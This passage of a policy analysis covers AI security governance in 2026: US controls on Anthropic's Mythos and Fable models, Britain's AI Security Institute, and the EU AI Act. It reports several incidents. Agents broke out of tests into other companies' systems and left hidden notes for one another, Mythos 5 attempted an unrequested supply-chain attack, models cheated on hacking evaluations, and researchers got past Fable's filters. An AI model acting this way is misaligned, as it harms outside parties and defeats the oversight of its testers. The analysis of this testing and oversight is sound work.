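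Warner was describing a test in which the government used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. An unnamed American official gave a milder version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), saying that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in the Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* adds that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing at the time. The NSA has declined to comment, so the public has only the senator's second-hand account and the anonymous official's correction.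 Even the milder version shows why a government would want such a model before its enemies had one.

### The government cuts off access

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the government used export control law to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

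The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's filters. The model had identified several software flaws for them and had written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

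Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that result, but it had outside support. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that removing the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous. If other models were nearly as good, attackers had little to gain from Fable, but defenders also lost less when it disappeared, which somewhat weakens the experts' second point.

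Some of those defenders worked for the American government and its allies. The NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own systems to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access too. The ban surprised the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

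On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were American organisations. Four days later the government lifted the controls on Fable, which returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

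### What the order requires

The order covers the defence of networks and the handling of new models. Most of its deadlines fell on 2 July or 1 August.

| Provision | Who benefits first | Benefit to other countries | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for defending military, intelligence and civilian federal networks | The US government | Small, mostly through published guidance | New patching rules for civilian agencies on 10 June |
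| Security tools for local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities | Americans who depend on them | Small | No dedicated funding |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | American infrastructure and software companies | Large when it leads to public patches | Operating by mid-July |
| A secret benchmark of models' hacking ability | The NSA and the developers it informs | Small | No published results |
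| Early access to the most capable models | The US government and its chosen partners | Depends on who the partners are | Framework finished in August but not published |
| Priority for prosecuting people who use AI in computer crime | Victims of hacking | Some, if the criminals also attack foreigners | No deadline |

The new patching rules came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. CISA (2026) told agencies to rank flaws by whether attackers already exploit them, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers could automate the exploit, and how much damage it would do. Agencies must fix some flaws within three days, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), and have 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines.

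Hospitals and utilities got advice instead. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director strongly encouraging other organisations to follow the same approach. But a rural hospital with one computer technician would need more staff and money to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, leaving it unclear who will pay for the new tools and services.

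### Patches help other countries, but unevenly

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is based in the Treasury and includes suppliers of open-source software, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its staff collect and check reports of flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. They also try to stop companies from duplicating each other's scans. This matters more now that AI has made scanning easy, because the volunteers who maintain many open-source programs could receive the same report from dozens of companies.

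The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as protection for American infrastructure. But anyone can use open-source software, so a repair made for a bank in Ohio can also protect a clinic in Kenya. Repairing this software is probably the part of the order with the highest jointness, because the United States has a strong reason to pay for it whatever other countries do and can't easily keep the benefit to itself.

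Patches can also do temporary harm. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. CISA warned that AI may shorten the time this takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American agencies install a patch in 3 days, a foreign hospital takes 30, and attackers need 10 to learn how to exploit the flaw. The agencies are protected before the attacks begin, but the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If attackers would never have found the flaw without the patch, the patch has made the hospital less safe during those 20 days. But attackers are now more likely to find such flaws themselves, because several companies sell models that can do it. In that case, leaving the flaw unpatched would expose the hospital indefinitely, so the best way to protect foreign hospitals would be to help them update faster.

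A list of unrepaired flaws is itself dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers, who could use a stolen list against any country. The NSA, which helps run the clearinghouse, spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Under the order, existing rules determine whether the agency may exploit a flaw before it is repaired.

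*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts consider the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. When the programme launched, the government had not explained how companies could join or how it would protect the information they supplied, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

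### Secret tests and trusted partners

The order's rules for new models apply to "covered frontier models". The NSA works with other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to qualify. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

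Some organisations have to get a powerful model first, because if a company released it to everyone on the same day, attackers could start looking for flaws as soon as defenders did. This head start does the most good worldwide if it goes to people who can repair widely used software, wherever they live, and much less if it goes to American banks that repair only their own systems. The order is meant to strengthen "critical infrastructure" and sets no criteria for choosing partners. Glasswing, a private programme, included organisations in more than 15 countries before the government began to take part in such choices.

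Secrecy has similarly mixed effects. A public benchmark would show criminals which models were most useful to them, and developers might train their models to score low on it. But other governments cannot run a secret test on models sold in their own countries, and outside researchers cannot check it for mistakes.

In August the administration finished the framework for early access and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the framework was complete but would not describe it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

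Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks and are closed (the developer does not let others download them). Officials want versions that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, they keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its use by the developer's own staff.

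Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt. These include the Chinese models that most worry the US government, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The government could hardly expect Chinese companies to volunteer for an NSA review. It could test their models after release, but by then it would be too late to keep a dangerous one from spreading, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

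### What the tests leave out

The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model even if it could help a terrorist make a pathogen. CAISI's agreements with developers are broader and allow tests for other national security risks, so the government may well check for biological dangers separately, though the order does not require it to. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security.

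The order also does not require tests for signs that people could lose control of a model. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why such tests matter. AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Nolan's summary of their account, OpenAI researchers traced the breach to early May, during an evaluation of an unreleased model. The agents were struggling with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where they shared partial solutions and divided up the work.

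A benchmark of hacking ability might have shown that these agents could break into another company, but not whether they would do so without permission. Bengio, Clare and colleagues include both ability and a tendency to use it harmfully among the conditions for a loss of control. The NSA's benchmark measures only ability, while the test at OpenAI also revealed something about the tendency. The breach was still far from a loss of control in their sense, since people could stop the agents.

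The review would probably also have come too late. Officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, and the OpenAI agents were working inside the company on a model it had not released. A company can use a model internally for months before offering it to anyone. The August framework's limits on staff access address internal use, but only while the government has the model.

More testing can add to the danger if the tests are badly contained. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. In Meta's case, a contractor, Irregular, had set up the test environment wrongly and given the model internet access it was not supposed to have. Irregular described Anthropic's case as the same kind of mistake and stressed that Meta's model had not escaped from a sealed environment. Any agency that measures hacking ability needs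 to prevent such mistakes, so safe testing methods would be worth sharing with other governments even if the results stayed secret.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. The companies promised independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also covers oversight by company boards. Auditors could examine how a company contains its agents, which the NSA's benchmark does not measure. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would risk its reputation rather than a fine.

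Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the project, although the order relies on CISA to help hospitals and utilities.

### When the weakness is in encryption

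National protection can also conflict with open defence in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Suppose an AI company's model found a serious weakness in a widely used encryption method, and the company told the NSA. The company and the agency would have to decide how soon to tell the public.

Banks can't replace an encryption method overnight, so publishing a weakness in it before a substitute is ready could expose people everywhere. A short period of secrecy can therefore protect other countries as well as the United States. But an intelligence agency can also use a secret weakness to read messages that their senders believe are safe. The longer the secrecy lasts, the more the benefit shifts from the public to the agency. Meanwhile, a rival with its own advanced model may find the same weakness, and cryptographers who never heard of it won't have started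 work on a replacement.

The same danger exists with ordinary software flaws, because OpenAI and other developers had released models with abilities similar to those of Mythos by August, according to Defense One (2026). But secrecy does more harm in cryptography, where defenders need more time to prepare. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, while a new encryption method needs years of public scrutiny before people can trust it.

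### The case for a voluntary scheme, and its critics

The order expressly rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a compulsory licence or approval process. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues that American companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them instead of burdening them. The administration wants the best and safest technology in use quickly, and says partnership will achieve this better than what it calls Biden's "top-down" regulation.

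The record of voluntary testing gives this argument some support. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and every major American developer had agreed to take part. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so testers could see what the underlying model could do.

Companies may cooperate only as long as it suits them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or if the 30-day period were too short. A company under pressure from rivals has the most reason to decline when testing is most needed, because a bad result could delay its launch.

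The government has also shown that it can compel companies when it wants to. It suspended Fable under export control law ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later that month it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Companies that saw this may feel they have little choice about joining a voluntary review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

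People who want stronger regulation also object to the secrecy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, and Warner wants compulsory tests before release. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that other lawmakers have called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and public procedures.

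The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes smaller changes that would keep the order's goals. The NSA now both sets the standard for covered models and judges which models meet it. Under the proposal, government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the standards independently, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST, the government's standards institute, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

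Public criteria could help other countries if they prioritized people who maintain software used worldwide, including those outside the United States. The assessors could also catch mistakes that the NSA would miss on its own. Neither change would by itself add tests for biological misuse and loss of control, or let foreign governments use the benchmark.

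## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing for misuse and funding open research

The National Security Agency keeps its benchmark for frontier models secret, but Britain publishes many of its test results. In early 2024, its AI Security Institute began testing models before their release, although few frontier models are British. The institute also gives away much of its testing software and pays scientists in other countries to study how people can keep control of advanced AI.

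### From safety to security

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. That November he announced an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. He argues that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework".

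The institute's remit was wide at first. In 2023 it aimed to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. SC Media UK reports that Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, described the institute as working on advanced AI safety "for the public interest".

In February 2025 a later technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would prioritise the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess frontier AI. Kyle said the change would protect British citizens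 "and those of our allies".

Critics objected to the topics the institute was dropping and to its new defence partnership. The institute had also dropped copyright from its remit, and the fact-checking organisation Full Fact was among those who protested, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from an American research institute critical of the AI industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and intelligence uses of frontier AI. It warned that these uses could themselves threaten national security because the models have security flaws.

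Kyle (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, that the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on". Kyle's department was dealing with bias through other work, such as a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supported ways to reduce discrimination.

The reply is only partly convincing. Officials don't need experts on pathogens to find out whether a recruitment tool discriminates against women, so another team can do that work. But the institute gets access to models before their release, and a team without that access can only look for bias afterwards.

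The institute's work has stayed broader than its name. Since the renaming, *Updates on AISI's work*, its list of publications, has included studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, why they flatter their users, and how much they raise productivity at work. Loss of control also stayed in the remit. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

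In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham's new government broke up Kyle's old department, and a minister told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

### A large staff with no power to compel

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, according to its *About* page. Its budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £60 million (about $80 million) a year from then until 2029/30, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. The American equivalent, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

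The institute pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, so the institute depends on finding people who want to do this work for much less.

By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026). It has no regulatory power, so it can't demand a model or stop a company from releasing one. The New York Times also reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how companies train their best models, although the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

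### Testing for help with weapons

A model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon only if it can provide useful information and does not refuse to. The institute's staff measure how well models answer scientific questions and guide people through laboratory work, and its red team tries to get past the models' refusals.

An entry on the institute in Kris Yotam's wiki quotes its December 2025 finding that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them. Making a weapon takes more than passing a test or completing one procedure, so this doesn't show that a novice could do it. But Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule it out after testing the models before release.

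The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. It reports them to the developers, who try to fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Fixing a widely used chatbot's safeguards protects people in every country where someone might have misused it, so this work has high jointness even when the institute keeps the details secret.

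Such repairs can't reach copies of open-weight models that users have already downloaded. In October 2026 the institute published a study of one alternative, removing dangerous material from the data before training. It tested this on open-weight protein models and found that the filtering worked without much damage to other abilities. However, the protection might not survive if a user trains the model further.

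### What the institute found out about Mythos

The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves many steps across several computers, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

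| Model | Full takeovers of the company network | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Completed the second simulation, Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | Not reported | 3 of 10 attempts |

The May results come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, since a model could go from three successes to six by luck alone. But no model had previously completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

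Real networks are harder to attack than these simulations, which had no staff defending them and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences. Mythos was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing, so an attacker who could pay for more computing might get further.

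British organisations got practical advice from the tests, such as installing updates promptly and controlling who has access to what. Anyone abroad could follow it too. Foreign governments also gained a check on Anthropic's claims by an organisation with no commercial interest.

In July 2026 the institute published a comparison that may be more useful to them. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that sees a dangerous skill in a new closed model can therefore expect anyone to be able to download a model with the same skill about half a year later.

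### When the tests themselves go wrong

The institute also studies whether models do things nobody asked them to do. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, just as recognising a test can make it look safer.

That summer one of the institute's own tests worked against its purpose. During a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute later traced part of this activity to Mythos 5, which had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) without being told to.

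Britain's safety testing had negative jointness for the people affected by the accident. The institute disclosed the accident, tightened the security of its tests and published an investigation in October. In September it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Other testers can learn from this without repeating the accident.

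The institute keeps many findings private and shares them only with certain companies and government agencies. Baroness Lloyd, then a minister, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the institute works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners. Withholding instructions for defeating a safeguard is reasonable, but countries that do not receive the findings may also miss warnings they could have used.

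### Where the money goes

The institute's grants are easier to follow than its overall budget, which DSIT published as a single line. Nobody outside can therefore say how much goes to national security testing and how much to research for everyone. An exact split might not mean much anyway, since testing whether a model can help someone work with pathogens serves both purposes.

| Programme | Money | Who could benefit abroad |
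|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, partly from other backers | Anyone who builds or uses advanced AI |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Countries facing similar misuse, where researchers publish |
| Systemic safety grants | About £4 million | Countries that use AI in similar hospitals and power grids |
| Extra money for the institute, October 2026 | £120 million | Depends on how the institute spends it |
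| AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | £100 million | Other countries, if Britain shares its warnings |

The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work ministers call critical to Britain's security, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The systemic grants went to 20 projects on what happens when essential services depend on AI (Cummings 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*).

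The Alignment Project is the clearest case of Britain paying for a global public good. It funds alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

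Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in eight countries. The three that it picked out in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* are all led from North America:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
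- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget.
- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which might let developers steer a model away from bad outcomes.

The share of the £27 million that came from British taxpayers is not public. Excluding OpenAI's money leaves £21.4 million, about a third of the institute's budget for 2025/26. Other companies, charities and governments also supported the fund, so the institute itself probably paid much less than that.

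The institute's free software may do as much good for less money. The institute released Inspect, its platform for testing language models, in April 2024, and has since added tools for studying what AI agents did during a test and for experimenting with ways to control them. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point. Any government can use it without asking permission, including Britain's rivals and governments with no testing programme of their own.

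More recent spending has favoured protection at home. The government had said a second round of alignment grants would open in summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme that year "unlikely", though the institute expected to run other academic grants.

In October the government announced about £600 million for AI security, the largest part of it for biosecurity (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). The biosecurity money includes funding for the new laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. The institute will get an extra £120 million, equal to half the funding in its four-year plan. The government's reason, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, is that Britain will benefit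 from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand the threats.

### Why pay for research that anyone can use?

Britain could have left alignment to the Americans, whose companies build most of the models and who would share the results of any published research. Ministers have mostly justified the spending by its domestic benefits. When the fund began, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* included Kyle's promise of growth, better public services and skilled jobs. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in February 2026 that trust was one of the biggest barriers to using AI, and that alignment research "tackles this head-on".

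The need for trustworthy AI gives Britain a reason to want alignment solved, but not a reason to pay for the research itself, because a British hospital would get the same trustworthy model if California had funded the work. Mistrust also hasn't stopped firms from adopting AI so far. DSIT reports that the proportion of British businesses using AI rose from 10 percent in January 2024 to 25 percent in January 2026, before the first alignment grants had been awarded.

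Access to AI companies is a better explanation, since Britain doesn't share it with everyone. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute gets models early because developers respect it. Its testers probably earn most of that respect, but a fund that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support gives the institute another reason to work with them. This access is insecure, though. The institute lost access to Mythos that same month, when the American government barred foreigners from using it, and goodwill at Anthropic could not have prevented that.

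Funding open research also helps Britain recruit skilled people. Researchers who have turned down much higher pay in San Francisco may want to work on hard problems and publish the answers, and a purely secret testing agency would find it harder to hire them. The institute's scientists advise the researchers it funds, so they hear about results and failed attempts that are never published. As with nuclear safety, much of the useful knowledge is not written down, and Britain keeps more of it by having the people who hold it in London.

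Reputation is another motive for Britain. The AI Security Institute says openly that it wants to "shape global policymaking", and ministers almost always call Britain a world leader when they mention the Alignment Project. The institute also coordinates an international network of similar bodies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. Seeking a reputation is selfish, but it gives Britain a reason to publish its research, because secret research wouldn't make it well known.

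None of this requires Britain to choose alignment in particular, and its own exposure to catastrophe probably helps to explain that choice. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned when the fund began that misaligned systems could act "beyond our ability to control". Britain relies on foreign models and couldn't protect itself from such a failure by testing at home. If an American company lost control of its model, the consequences might still reach Britain.

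Britain would still be tempted to free ride if its exposure to AI risk were its only reason to act. The coalition reduces that temptation by making safety research cheaper for Britain. If each pound Britain spends attracts another that would otherwise have gone to something else, Britain gets twice as much research for its money, and work that wasn't worth funding alone may become worth funding. If the companies and charities would have funded the same work anyway, Britain still gets the credit, but the coalition does much less for the world.

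A mixture of these motives explains the spending better than any single one. A government that mainly feared losing control of AI would be unlikely to have let the alignment grants lapse in 2026, just as models were breaking out of tests. But biosecurity also protects against global catastrophe, and some of the institute's extra £120 million may still go to alignment. Britain has most reliably done open work that also helps its own testers, such as Inspect.

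Some people have called for regulation that would give Britain a legal right to test models. This would make Britain less dependent on the companies' goodwill, which would weaken one of its reasons for being generous with research. It would also be risky for a country of Britain's size, because a company that disliked the law could sell its models elsewhere.

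## The EU AI Act: a trusted home market and rules that travel

Few AI companies would give up a market of 450 million people, so the European Union can legally require things of them that Britain has to request. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and covers AI ranging from software that sorts job applications to the world's most capable models. The EU passed it mainly to improve its own market, but part of the law deals with catastrophic risk.

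### Why safety rules might raise sales

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the AI tools for reading hospital scans are safe and worth €100 per scan, and the other half are unreliable and worth €20. A hospital that can't tell which is which will pay at most the average, €60. If a safe tool costs €70 per scan to supply, its maker will leave the market. Hospitals will then pay no more than €20, because they know that only unreliable tools remain.

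A trustworthy test could bring the safe tools back. If testing adds €10 per scan, the maker can sell a safe tool for anything between €80 and €100, and both sides gain. If testing adds €35, a safe tool costs €105 and no hospital will buy it. This argument therefore supports safety rules only when they are not too expensive to meet. It also supports common rules, because a maker that needs one approval for 27 countries can spread the cost over far more customers.

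Under Article 1 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), the law's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, uses the example of a job applicant who can't find out why an AI system rejected them. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan.

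The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* justifies the military exclusion partly by the EU treaties and partly by the special nature of defence policy. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, argues that the national security exception conflicts with earlier EU case law and that the line between national and public security is hard to draw. The EU has left out the area in which the White House asked for the most assurance. Europe's armies still have reason to want reliable weapons, but each government has to ensure that reliability itself.

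### Where a market law reaches catastrophic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

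Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the companies that provide these models have four duties:

- testing the model by current methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assessing and reducing systemic risks "at Union level"
- reporting serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay
- protecting the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

Most companies meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes how a company should decide whether a model is safe enough.

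The company first lists the systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that every list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company works out how harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance. For example, a model might reach one limit if it could guide a trained biologist through making a pathogen, and a higher limit if it could guide a beginner. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or users may get round its safeguards.

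Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, they have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and they may have to restrict or withdraw the model. They send a report explaining their judgement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

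The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

These are close to the safety cases and incident reports that the scientists in Venice asked for, and they come from a law about selling products. The main difference is that the Code lets each company choose its own limits and judge its own risks, while the Venice statement called for independent auditors to check each safety case. The Code provides for outside evaluators, but a company can sometimes go without them if it explains why. Companies may also black out parts of their reports when another country's national security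 laws require it, so the AI Office might never see how a model scored on the NSA's secret hacking benchmark.

The duty is to reduce risks "at Union level", but when the risk is a pandemic or a loss of control, most of the benefit is global. A pathogen made in Asia with a chatbot's help could kill Europeans within weeks, so a company can't protect Europe from it by applying safeguards only to European users.

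The EU also supplies this protection cheaply. Britain paid for alignment research out of its own budget, but the EU pays only for officials to enforce the law, and companies pay for the testing and safeguards. Most of these companies are American, so much of the cost falls on their shareholders and on customers around the world. A state that can pass the cost to foreigners has less reason to free ride, though their government may object.

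### What applies now and what has slipped

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The law firm Cooley compares the old dates with the new ones.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
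| Machine-readable marks on content from systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check that they did. These delays had made the burden heavier than expected. Legislators also weakened some rules permanently. They narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened employers' duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Most high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which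 has its own safety law.

Politics also contributed to the slow start. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that attributes it partly to fears about Europe's competitiveness and concludes that a law once hailed as a blueprint has become a cautionary tale.

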